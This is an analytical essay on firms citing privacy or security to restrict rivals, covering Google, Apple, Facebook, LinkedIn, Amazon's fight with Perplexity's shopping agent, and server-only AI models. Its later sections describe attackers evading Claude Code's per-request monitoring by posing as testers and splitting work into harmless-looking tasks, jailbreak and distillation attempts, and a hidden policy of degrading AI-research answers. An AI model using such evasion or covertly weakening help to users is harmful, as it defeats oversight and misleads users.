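Google had changed its plans before the CMA published these figures. In July 2024 it said that it would keep third-party cookies and ask Chrome users whether they wanted them. In April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask. The CMA then proposed to release Google from its commitments, and all fifteen organisations that responded opposed this. Several pointed out that Google had described only its present plans and could change them again. The CMA answered that its concerns had depended on the plan to remove the cookies, and that it could fine Google for giving it misleading information or open a new case. It released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025.

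On the same day Google retired most of the tools, including Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, gave their low adoption as one reason. Grib and colleagues also found low adoption when they visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. At the start, about 8% of the sites where their crawler could accept tracking used Protected Audience, and by the end almost none did. Only 50 companies called any of the tools in the first week. Companies had little reason to invest in a substitute for third-party cookies once Google had said the cookies would stay. Chrome's notice about Topics, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, predicted that use would fall because advertisers could go on targeting people with those cookies.

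Google's competitors kept the signal they depended on, and in that sense competition survived, but Chrome users gained almost no new protection from tracking. In January 2026, third parties still set ordinary cookies, which can be used to track people between sites, on about 70% of the websites that Grib and colleagues tested in Chrome. The CMA considered its concern about user choice resolved because people would keep much the same options they had before the project began.

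These facts do not prove that the CMA's oversight stopped the privacy reform. The commitments allowed Google to remove the cookies after the waiting period, but Google never tested this. Advertisers and publishers opposed the plan, the tools performed poorly, and Google had its own revenue to consider. A more modest conclusion is that the CMA could prevent Google from protecting privacy in a self-serving way but could not, in this case, make it protect privacy at all.

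Mozilla took a simpler approach. Since 2021, its Firefox browser has by default kept a separate set of cookies for each site a person visits, so an advertising company cannot use them to connect visits to different sites. Chrome could do the same without running auctions or maintaining a register of approved companies. This would not obviously be better for competition, because publishers would lose the shared signal without a substitute, while Google would still have its search data. Mozilla could make this change more easily because it does not run an advertising business of Google's size.

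### Apple's prompt

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency on 26 April 2021 without first negotiating the change with a regulator. The feature requires apps to ask permission through a prompt before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. If the person refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier from that app. Advertising and media associations had already asked the French competition authority to stop the change. The authority declined to intervene before the launch but continued to investigate.

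Apple also sells adverts, for instance in the App Store, using data from its own services. It did not ask users of its own apps for permission until iOS 15, when it introduced a single prompt for its own "personalized advertising". France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined it for not asking earlier. Other companies had to show both Apple's prompt and their own in France, because Apple's did not meet the requirements for valid consent under French law. Users could stop these companies' tracking by refusing once, but had to agree twice to allow it.

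If 60% of people agreed to each prompt, and their two answers were unrelated, only 36% would agree to both. In practice, most people who agree once would probably agree again, so the difference would be smaller, but it would still favour the company that had to ask only once.

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for abusing its dominant position. Its press release, *Targeted advertising*, states that it did not object to Apple's aim but found the way Apple had carried it out "neither necessary for nor proportionate with" the protection of personal data. The CNIL, the French privacy regulator, had advised that a few changes to Apple's prompt would let it serve as legal consent, and that "a marginal improvement" would keep the protection. The finding that a less restrictive alternative existed is unusually clear because it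 came from the regulator responsible for privacy. The Autorité's *regarding practices implemented in the sector for mobile application advertising* (2025) adds that the prompt hurt smaller publishers most, since they depended on data from other companies while Apple had plenty of its own.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) also fined Apple €98,635,416.67 for abuse of a dominant position. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority imposed EUR 98.6 million fine against Apple* reports that the authority objected to the double request for consent, which Apple had imposed unilaterally and which the authority considered disproportionate. The law firm Portolano's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse* reports that the authority also found that the arrangement helped Apple's advertising sales by letting it collect more valuable data than outside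 developers could.

Apple said it would appeal Italy's fine and defended its "strong privacy protections", according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025). It has also appealed in France, where the Paris court had not ruled on the merits by April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

Apple has a reasonable argument for treating the two kinds of data differently. Many people would mind less if Apple remembered what they did in its own store than if an unfamiliar company combined their behaviour across many apps. This could justify a special warning about outside tracking. It does not explain why Apple's prompt could not also serve as the consent the law required, which was the French authority's main complaint.

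But changing the prompt can weaken it. In August 2026 the German competition authority, which had found that Apple gave its own apps more favourable prompts, accepted binding promises from Apple (Deccan Chronicle, *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says*, 2026). The word "tracking" will disappear from the prompt in Germany and several other European countries (Rechsteiner, *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*, 2026), although the CNIL had listed the mention of tracking among the protections that an improved prompt would keep.

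Two journalists at the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org criticized the likely result. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expected longer and more complicated consent requests. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argued that the authority had diluted a warning that worked well. Reuter also noted that newspaper publishers had pressed for the case. Publishers earn money from targeted adverts, so the competition argument had commercial backers in this dispute, as safety arguments often do.

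### Effects on tracking, advertisers and app makers

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after Apple introduced its prompt. Apps could no longer read the advertising identifier without permission, which hindered smaller data brokers. But the newer versions contained about as many tracking components as the old ones, and many still collected technical details that could identify a phone indirectly, a practice known as fingerprinting. The researchers concluded that the change made individuals harder to track and also strengthened companies with large stores of first-party data.

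There is also some evidence that people avoided harm. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), Bo Bian and colleagues compared US zip codes with more and fewer iPhone users. After the prompt was introduced, a 10% larger share of iPhone users was associated with roughly 3% fewer financial fraud complaints. The comparison cannot show which companies' loss of data explains the difference, but it measures an outcome that matters to people and that studies of advertising revenue leave out.

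Small advertisers probably bore much of the cost. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt et al., 2022) reports a randomised experiment on more than 70,000 advertisers in which Meta, the owner of Facebook, delivered some adverts without data from other companies' apps and sites. The median cost of winning an additional customer rose by about a third, and small advertisers appeared to suffer most. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which opposed Apple's change, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. The experiment removed all outside data, whereas Apple's prompt removed only part of it, so a third is better read as an upper estimate of the prompt's effect.

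App makers adapted more than some had feared. *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem* (Cristobal Cheyre and colleagues, 2023) compared Apple's store with Google's and found no exodus of developers from the iPhone. Developers used fewer components for advertising and more for payments and logins. This shift can also benefit Apple through its App Store commission, although the study does not show that Apple introduced the prompt for that reason.

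### When a state makes the rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison because the lawmakers who wrote it had no advertising business. It requires a legal basis, often consent, for collecting personal data. Websites use dozens of outside vendors for services such as adverts and visitor statistics, and the regulation made each one a legal risk.

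*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop small vendors and keep large ones, so concentration among vendors, measured by the sum of the squares of their market shares, rose by 17%. The same rise would occur if a market leader's share went from 40% to 49% while three equal rivals divided the rest. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

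*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Christian Peukert and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a larger group of more than 110,000 websites, followed until six months after the law took effect. Vendors generally lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and visitor statistics. Websites outside the law's reach also cut back on vendors.

A rule can therefore favour the largest companies even when nobody designs it to. A website owner worried about fines may trust a vendor with a large legal department, and a company with its own data needs fewer partners. A neutral party would not be tempted to write the rule in its own favour, as Apple arguably did with the two prompts, but the largest companies would still have these advantages.

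By the end of 2018, the overall increase in concentration that Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured had disappeared. The fall in the number of vendors had disappeared too, so websites were again sharing visitors' data with about as many companies as before. In advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, the effects lasted. The study therefore gives little reason to expect concentration to fade while the protection remains.

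## Closed interfaces on social networks and messaging services

A social network can let other companies' programs connect to it through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program uses another's functions. A dating app can then tell two strangers which friends they share, and a calendar can fill in birthdays. The network gets features it did not have to build, and developers get an audience they could not have gathered themselves, usually for free. (AI companies now sell access to many of their models through the same kind of channel.)

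As a network grows, it gains less from letting outside developers use its API. While it is small, each new app gives people another reason to join. Once nearly everyone has joined, another app adds little, and API traffic shows the network which apps are doing well enough to become competitors. By then, developers have built their products around the API, and the network can charge for access, narrow it, or withdraw it from chosen apps with little loss to itself.

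But the danger to users also grows with the network. A network with a billion members attracts more data thieves than one with a million, and every connected app is another place from which data can leak. A company that closes its API to protect people may therefore do so at the same time, and give the same reason, as one that wants to weaken competitors. Outsiders can rarely tell the difference, though in Facebook's case a lawsuit revealed the company's own emails.

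### Friends who never installed the app

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. An app could read the profile of the person who installed it and much of what that person's friends had shared. In 2011 the FTC complained that friends' apps could get even information that people had limited to "Friends Only." Facebook settled and agreed to obtain consent before sharing data, but it left this access in place. Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, later said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and "all of us" had known the access continued, according to the DCMS Committee's *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), the report of a UK House of Commons inquiry. Allan said the company had believed that its privacy settings amounted to consent.

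In April 2014 Facebook announced a new version of its API that would stop apps from reading data about users' friends who had not installed them. Existing apps had a year to adapt. During that year Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, and Facebook later estimated that it had exposed the data of up to 87 million.

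The UK's privacy regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum at the time. Facebook appealed, arguing that there was no evidence British users' data had been passed on. The regulator replied that Facebook had broken the law by letting apps collect people's information without their informed consent. It is doubtful that the data swayed any voters, but the privacy harm doesn't depend on that. The 2014 restriction addressed a real danger, but it came late. The DCMS Committee concluded that full compliance with the 2011 settlement would have prevented the scandal.

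### What Facebook's executives wrote

Six4Three, a small company whose app Pikinis searched friends' photos for pictures of people in swimwear, sued Facebook after losing access to those photos. It obtained internal Facebook emails, which a California court then sealed. In November 2018 a UK parliamentary committee ordered Six4Three's founder, who was visiting London on business, to hand over the emails, and it published 250 pages of them that December.

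In October 2012 Zuckerberg suggested charging developers perhaps ten cents per user per year to read data, including data about friends, which they could cover by buying Facebook adverts. Later that month he wrote that he was coming round to restricting developers' access to friends' data. Without such a limit, he thought, Facebook could make money from developers only by offering them payment services and adverts. He was sceptical of a colleague's worry about leaks, because he could not think of a case where data had passed from one developer to another "and caused a real issue for us". In September 2013 another employee drafted talking points under which apps would have to spend $250,000 a year on Facebook's mobile adverts to keep their access to data.

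When the emails came out, Zuckerberg replied that people had raised many ideas and that Facebook had in the end kept the platform free. The talking points prove that there was a plan, but not how many developers had to pay. They also show executives discussing the restriction as a source of revenue well before Facebook publicly presented it as a defence against abusive apps.

Solon and Farivar (2019), in *Leaked documents show Facebook leveraged user data to fight rivals*, reported on a later, larger leak of almost 7,000 pages. One executive wrote that an announcement about quality and user experience could provide "a good umbrella" for removing parts of the API. In a February 2014 email, an employee invited colleagues to review the "Switcharoo Plan", which tied the removals to an unrelated login update that gave people more control over their privacy. The Benton Institute's *Mark Zuckerberg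 leveraged Facebook user data to fight rivals and help friends*, a summary of NBC's reporting, likewise describes a strategy of presenting such moves to the public as privacy protection.

Facebook's unequal treatment of apps is harder to explain away than a careless email. The company kept "whitelists" of apps that had access others lacked, and one employee counted 5,200 such apps in November 2013. Shortly before the old API closed in 2015, Netflix expected to keep receiving data on "all friends, not just connected friends", and Airbnb and Lyft also received special access. In another exchange, employees sorted more than 40,000 apps by whether cutting them off might bring bad press or disrupt business, and by whether they were useful to Facebook or competed with it. The committee's account includes no category for the risk to users. Sam Lessin, an executive, wanted to cut off all lifestyle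 apps "because we are ultimately competitive with all of them".

Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) objected that Six4Three had selected the emails to suit its case, and said that the extensions were short and kept people from losing functions while developers updated their apps. The need for updates could explain an agreement signed a few weeks before the deadline, but it fits less well with the talks in March 2015, when Facebook offered the dating app Tinder new APIs while seeking to use the name "Moments", which Tinder had protected.

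The timing of one cut-off provides separate evidence. On 24 January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos. The same day, a Facebook executive proposed shutting off Vine's access to friends' data unless anyone objected, and Zuckerberg answered "Yup, go for it." Facebook did not claim to be protecting privacy. Softpedia's *Facebook doesn't want apps replicating existing functionality* (2013) reported that Facebook told developers that most of them had nothing to fear. Thousands of other apps, later including Kogan's quiz, could keep reading the same kind of data for another two years. The evidence does not support the committee's view that such cut-offs inevitably ruined the businesses concerned. Vine lasted until 2016, when Twitter gave it up, partly because it had stopped attracting users.

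Facebook had a privacy reason to restrict access to friends' data, but it apparently acted mainly for other reasons. The privacy rationale may therefore have been a pretext, even though the restriction was necessary. The harm came from the delay and the exemptions. A company concerned mainly with protecting friends' data would have acted soon after 2011 and would have had much less use for a whitelist.

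### The 2018 lockdown

In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Facebook cut back what apps could read from its pages, groups and events. Some of the changes closed serious holes. Strangers had been using phone numbers and email addresses to look up people's profiles, and Facebook disabled that search. But Facebook also began requiring developers to get its approval before collecting posts from public pages, which anyone could read by visiting them.

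Researchers had used that access to study how political parties and news outlets spread their messages. Netvizz, a tool from the University of Amsterdam that collected such posts, lost much of its function and later shut down. Facebook instead offered selected data through a partnership with academics. It released the main dataset in 2020, after long delays, with random noise added to protect individuals. In 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Researchers had therefore been drawing conclusions from a skewed sample, with no independent way to check it.

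In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising through a browser extension, which volunteers had installed to share the adverts they saw. Facebook cited privacy and its obligations under an FTC order made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The privacy concern had some basis, because the data included advertisers' names and some advertisers are private individuals. But an FTC official wrote publicly to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook's control over access also let it decide who could study the platform.

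### The FTC's claims about the API

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, mainly over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency also alleged that Facebook had given apps access to its APIs only if they did not compete with it or promote its competitors.

Judge James Boasberg of the federal court in Washington rejected that part of the case in June 2021. He held that a company generally has no duty to deal with its competitors, so a policy of refusing them access was lawful in itself. Cutting off particular apps might have been illegal, but the cut-offs had happened in 2013, and the FTC could seek an injunction only against a violation that was under way or about to happen. When he let a revised complaint proceed in January 2022, he again excluded the API claims, because Facebook had dropped the policy in December 2018, just as the committee was publishing the emails. A similar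 suit by a group of states also failed, largely because the states had waited too long. The FTC lost the rest of its case in November 2025, when Boasberg ruled after a trial that it had not proved that Facebook's owner, Meta, still held a monopoly.

None of these rulings decided whether Facebook's privacy rationale was honest. The best evidence about the cut-offs emerged more than five years after they happened, and by then the FTC had no legal remedy for them.

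### LinkedIn profiles and iMessage

hiQ Labs collected public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional network, and used them to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. In 2017 LinkedIn ordered it to stop and blocked its software, citing members' privacy. More than 50 million members had chosen not to have changes to their profiles announced, since an update can alert an employer that somebody is job-hunting. But LinkedIn had known about hiQ's business for some time, and it was preparing a competing product. It also sold recruiters a service that told them when a person's profile changed, without that person's knowledge. The Ninth Circuit gave the privacy argument little weight for that reason, and in 2022 it upheld an order that let hiQ continue while the case went on. It doubted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking, applies to pages that anyone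 can open.

LinkedIn eventually won on different grounds. The trial judge found that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Its business had collapsed long before. Despite LinkedIn's inconsistency, this kind of collection, known as scraping, can do harm. Clearview AI, for example, built a facial recognition service for police out of billions of photos scraped from public websites.

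Apple had a stronger security rationale in its dispute with Beeper. In December 2023 Beeper released Beeper Mini, which let Android phones use iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Its developers had worked out how Apple's servers recognise an Apple device and imitated the credentials. Apple blocked the app within days, saying that the technique could expose information about messages and let in spam and phishing. Beeper gave up after several rounds of repairs and blocks. Spammers could have imitated the credentials in the same way, so Apple had good reason to block this method.

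The block also returned conversations between iPhones and Android phones to ordinary text messages, which lack the end-to-end encryption that Beeper Mini had provided. Emails from the Epic trial showed that Apple had once considered an Android version of iMessage, and that Federighi had objected because it would remove an obstacle to iPhone families giving their children Android phones. The danger of false credentials explains why Apple blocked Beeper Mini, but Apple could have safely offered other services an official connection with proper credentials. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to do this without weakening its encryption, though the European Commission decided in 2024 not to extend the duty to iMessage.

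### Amazon and the shopping agents

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself in its user-agent string, a short text that identifies the visiting program to a website. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome instead. Amazon says it blocked the assistant in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the string.

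In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) cited reports that attackers could hijack Perplexity's assistant to steal data, and complained that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details. He also objected that the assistant might not choose the best price and did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. The security complaints concern a danger to Amazon's customers, but customers could decide for themselves whether to accept the shopping drawbacks.

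Perplexity called Amazon's threat "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon has money at stake, because an agent that picks products for its user doesn't need to look at the adverts. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, and promotes its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

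A milder measure is to require agents to identify themselves, so that Amazon can block the ones that prove unsafe and admit the rest. But Amazon could then also block an agent for any other reason, which gives Perplexity a motive to hide its agent. Amazon's own Buy for Me tool places orders on other retailers' websites. Amazon listed some small retailers' products without asking, and they complained early in 2026. It lets retailers opt out, which is the choice it wants Perplexity to respect.

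Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart. Facebook had set a precedent in its case against Power Ventures, which displayed people's contacts from several networks on one page. Mondaq explains that the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have shared their logins. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon accounts, finding that a user's permission did not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

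The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith, who had also written the opinion on Apple's links, reasoned that the user gains access to Amazon and the assistant is only a tool, since Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution, and he called the security evidence weak. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon. Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court and left open whether Perplexity might control an assistant closely enough to be liable. Amazon had not shown enough danger to justify an immediate ban, but the evidence does not establish that such agents are safe.

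*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon took that route, as LinkedIn had. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. Amazon can win on breach of contract without proving that an agent puts anyone's account at risk, so the courts may never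 settle how dangerous these agents are.

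## AI models offered only through a company's own servers

A company that offers an AI model only through an API keeps the model's weights on its own servers, or on those of a cloud provider that applies the company's rules. The weights are the learned numbers that determine the model's answers, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Customers send requests and get answers back, so the company handles every use of the model. Facebook and Amazon, by contrast, could shut out a program that connected to their services but had no say in what it did elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models only through an API.

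### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer at a payments firm asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to look for weak points in the firm's login page. The request carries a key that identifies the firm's account, and Anthropic's servers check that the account may use the model. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse, then examine the request. They will probably stop it, because a thief could send the same words. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, if the programmer is using one of Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and a notice tells the programmer so. Through the API, the firm's software gets a refusal with a reason code, though the firm can choose to have Opus answer automatically.

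If the programmer asks for something harmless, the classifiers let it through, Fable 5 writes an answer, and the classifiers check that too. Anthropic normally keeps the request and the answer for 30 days, while other automated systems search the stored traffic for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic can change any of these stages for all its customers at once, for example by tightening a classifier or replacing the model. It can also raise the price or close the firm's account.

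### The argument for structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gave this arrangement its name and its main defence. Software is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. A developer that releases the information loses control of the tool, and releasing only part of the information doesn't solve this. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. This made the model unusable for people who could not find a substitute for that code, but anyone who found one could use the model without restriction. An API avoids this problem by letting people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Shevlane compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

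For server-only access to work, the developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the model or building their own version, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. Developers can try to protect a copy on someone else's computer, such as by encrypting the weights, but Shevlane called this an uphill struggle.

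His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It also wanted customers to build narrow products, such as a mathematics tutor. A customer could make one by putting each pupil's question after a few sample questions and answers, including one in which the tutor declines to discuss an election. OpenAI could read this template, so it could notice if the tutor started answering questions on any subject.

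OpenAI did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, and in November 2022 it released its own, ChatGPT. OpenAI may well have been sincere about the earlier rule, since GPT-3 easily produced offensive text and the company trained its models to behave better before releasing ChatGPT. But the rule had discouraged customers from entering a market that OpenAI later entered itself.

Shevlane acknowledged that commercial factors partly motivated the GPT-3 arrangement, and he discussed the objection that structured access centralizes power. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, and that one organisation could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets access. He also doubted that releasing a model spreads power. People who download it can use it freely but gain no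 say in how others use it, and many AI tools, such as those for monitoring employees, mostly help people who already have authority.

Shevlane is right that downloading a model gives nobody a say in the developer's decisions, but a company with its own copy can reject the developer's new terms and keep working. An API customer who rejects them has to find another supplier, and may have only a few days to do it.

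### What monitoring catches and misses

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had posed as security testers and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts as it found them and warned the targets. If the group had used a downloaded model, no AI company could have seen the requests or closed an account.

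Anthropic still found the group only after some of the break-ins had worked, because each request had passed when checked on its own. Companies' misuse reports cover only the attacks they noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes recent misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it by people using business customers' stolen credentials. The account check doesn't stop these people, who can be detected only by their unusual behaviour.

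An API doesn't fully protect a model, because a competitor can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to distill Claude in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its launch post for the two models. Limiting the number of requests slows distillation but also restricts ordinary customers.

The classifiers in Fable 5 were hard to get past. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. To make the classifiers this robust, Anthropic accepted that they would block many harmless requests. It reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they covered most questions about biology and chemistry,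 so biologists who chose Fable 5 mostly got answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

Even so, a company that runs its own model can correct such mistakes for everyone, whereas people who have downloaded a flawed model may keep using it for years. That ability improves safety. Anthropic used it twice in Fable 5's first month, once after customers objected to a safeguard and once after the US government did.

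### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic's launch post of 9 June 2026 listed three subjects on which Fable 5 would hand over to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The 319-page system card described a fourth restriction. Fable 5 would give weaker help with building the most advanced language models, including the systems that train them and the design of AI chips, and users would not be told. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adding a small set of trained weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Distillation had a separate, visible safeguard.

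Anthropic's reason was that recent models had become able to speed up their own development. It worried about the pace of AI progress, and especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical barrier would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

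Within hours, researchers were accusing Anthropic of sabotage. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for research in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would still use its own best model for AI research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the company's lead over everyone else would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease also involves building AI.

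Anthropic apologised the next day and made the restriction visible. Requests that trigger it now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice or, through the API, produce a refusal with a reason. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had hidden the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. With a hidden one, Anthropic said, it could target requests more narrowly, launch sooner and block fewer harmless requests.

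The explanation is plausible, because someone who sees a refusal learns where the boundary is. But people flagged by mistake can't find out if the safeguard is hidden. A researcher might abandon a good idea because Fable 5 had deliberately given poor advice about it, and would have no reason to complain. Complaints are one of the main ways a company discovers its classifier's mistakes, so hiding the safeguard also made it harder to check the claim that it made few of them.

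The 0.03% estimate is weak evidence of the effect on competition. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* argues that Fable 5's safeguards in general can matter a great deal to the market while barely changing the average, because they fall on the most advanced users. If the affected organisations produced 1% of all traffic, the restriction would affect about 3% of their requests, and if they produced 0.1%, it would affect about 30%. Few companies train frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time), so a restriction aimed precisely at them would always look tiny as a share of all traffic.

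Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. It had described the risk in a February report, months before the launch, and Anthropic itself disclosed the restriction. But a heading in the revised system card still refers to the first version as "competitive use safeguards", and the restriction applied equally to careful and careless developers, although the stated concern was carelessness. Anthropic planned to let vetted biologists use the model without the biology safeguards. A similar exemption for vetted AI researchers would be less restrictive, but Anthropic would then have to judge its own competitors' safety. The restriction also offers limited protection while other companies sell models nearly as good, because developers whom Anthropic refuses can use those instead.

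### Thirty days of customers' data

Some businesses had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which it did not store their requests or the answers. From 9 June, they had to give this up to use Fable 5, Mythos 5 (the same model with fewer safeguards) or any later model of similar ability. People with ordinary consumer accounts saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

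Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping one version will get past the safeguards. It also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only when a system compares many requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gives a similar example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another.

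Stored requests can also reveal a customer's plans to a supplier that may compete with it. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety, to let a small group of approved reviewers read only what its controls released, and to record each access in a log that reviewers could not alter. Privacy obligations still kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and Microsoft restricted its employees' use of them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

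In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the company, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic had little reason to invent a danger to justify a rule that would drive away banks, so its safety rationale was probably sincere, though calling the rule essential was probably too strong. About a week later, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a milder system that OpenAI was testing with a few customers. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, which stay on the customer's own servers or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but cannot read the text.

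Less than three months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic followed with its own design, which it developed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search it, and warnings go to the customer's staff. This suits cases such as a thief stealing a bank's password. It looks weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the design doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to see the evidence, although the classifiers still check each request.

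Anthropic did not drop the rule entirely, despite CX Today's headline. *Covered Models*, its list of affected models, still set a 30-day minimum by default in November, when Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible businesses could have zero retention for a limited time while they waited for the new system, but Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw that option. Anthropic decides who gets the milder measure and for how long.

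### Customers who become competitors

Many companies sell products that run on another company's model. Windsurf, which made a coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025 after reports that OpenAI wanted to buy it. Anthropic gave it less than five days' notice, according to the website The State of AI. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase later fell through. That summer Anthropic also cut off OpenAI in a dispute over benchmarking, and in January 2026 it blocked engineers at Elon Musk's company xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool.

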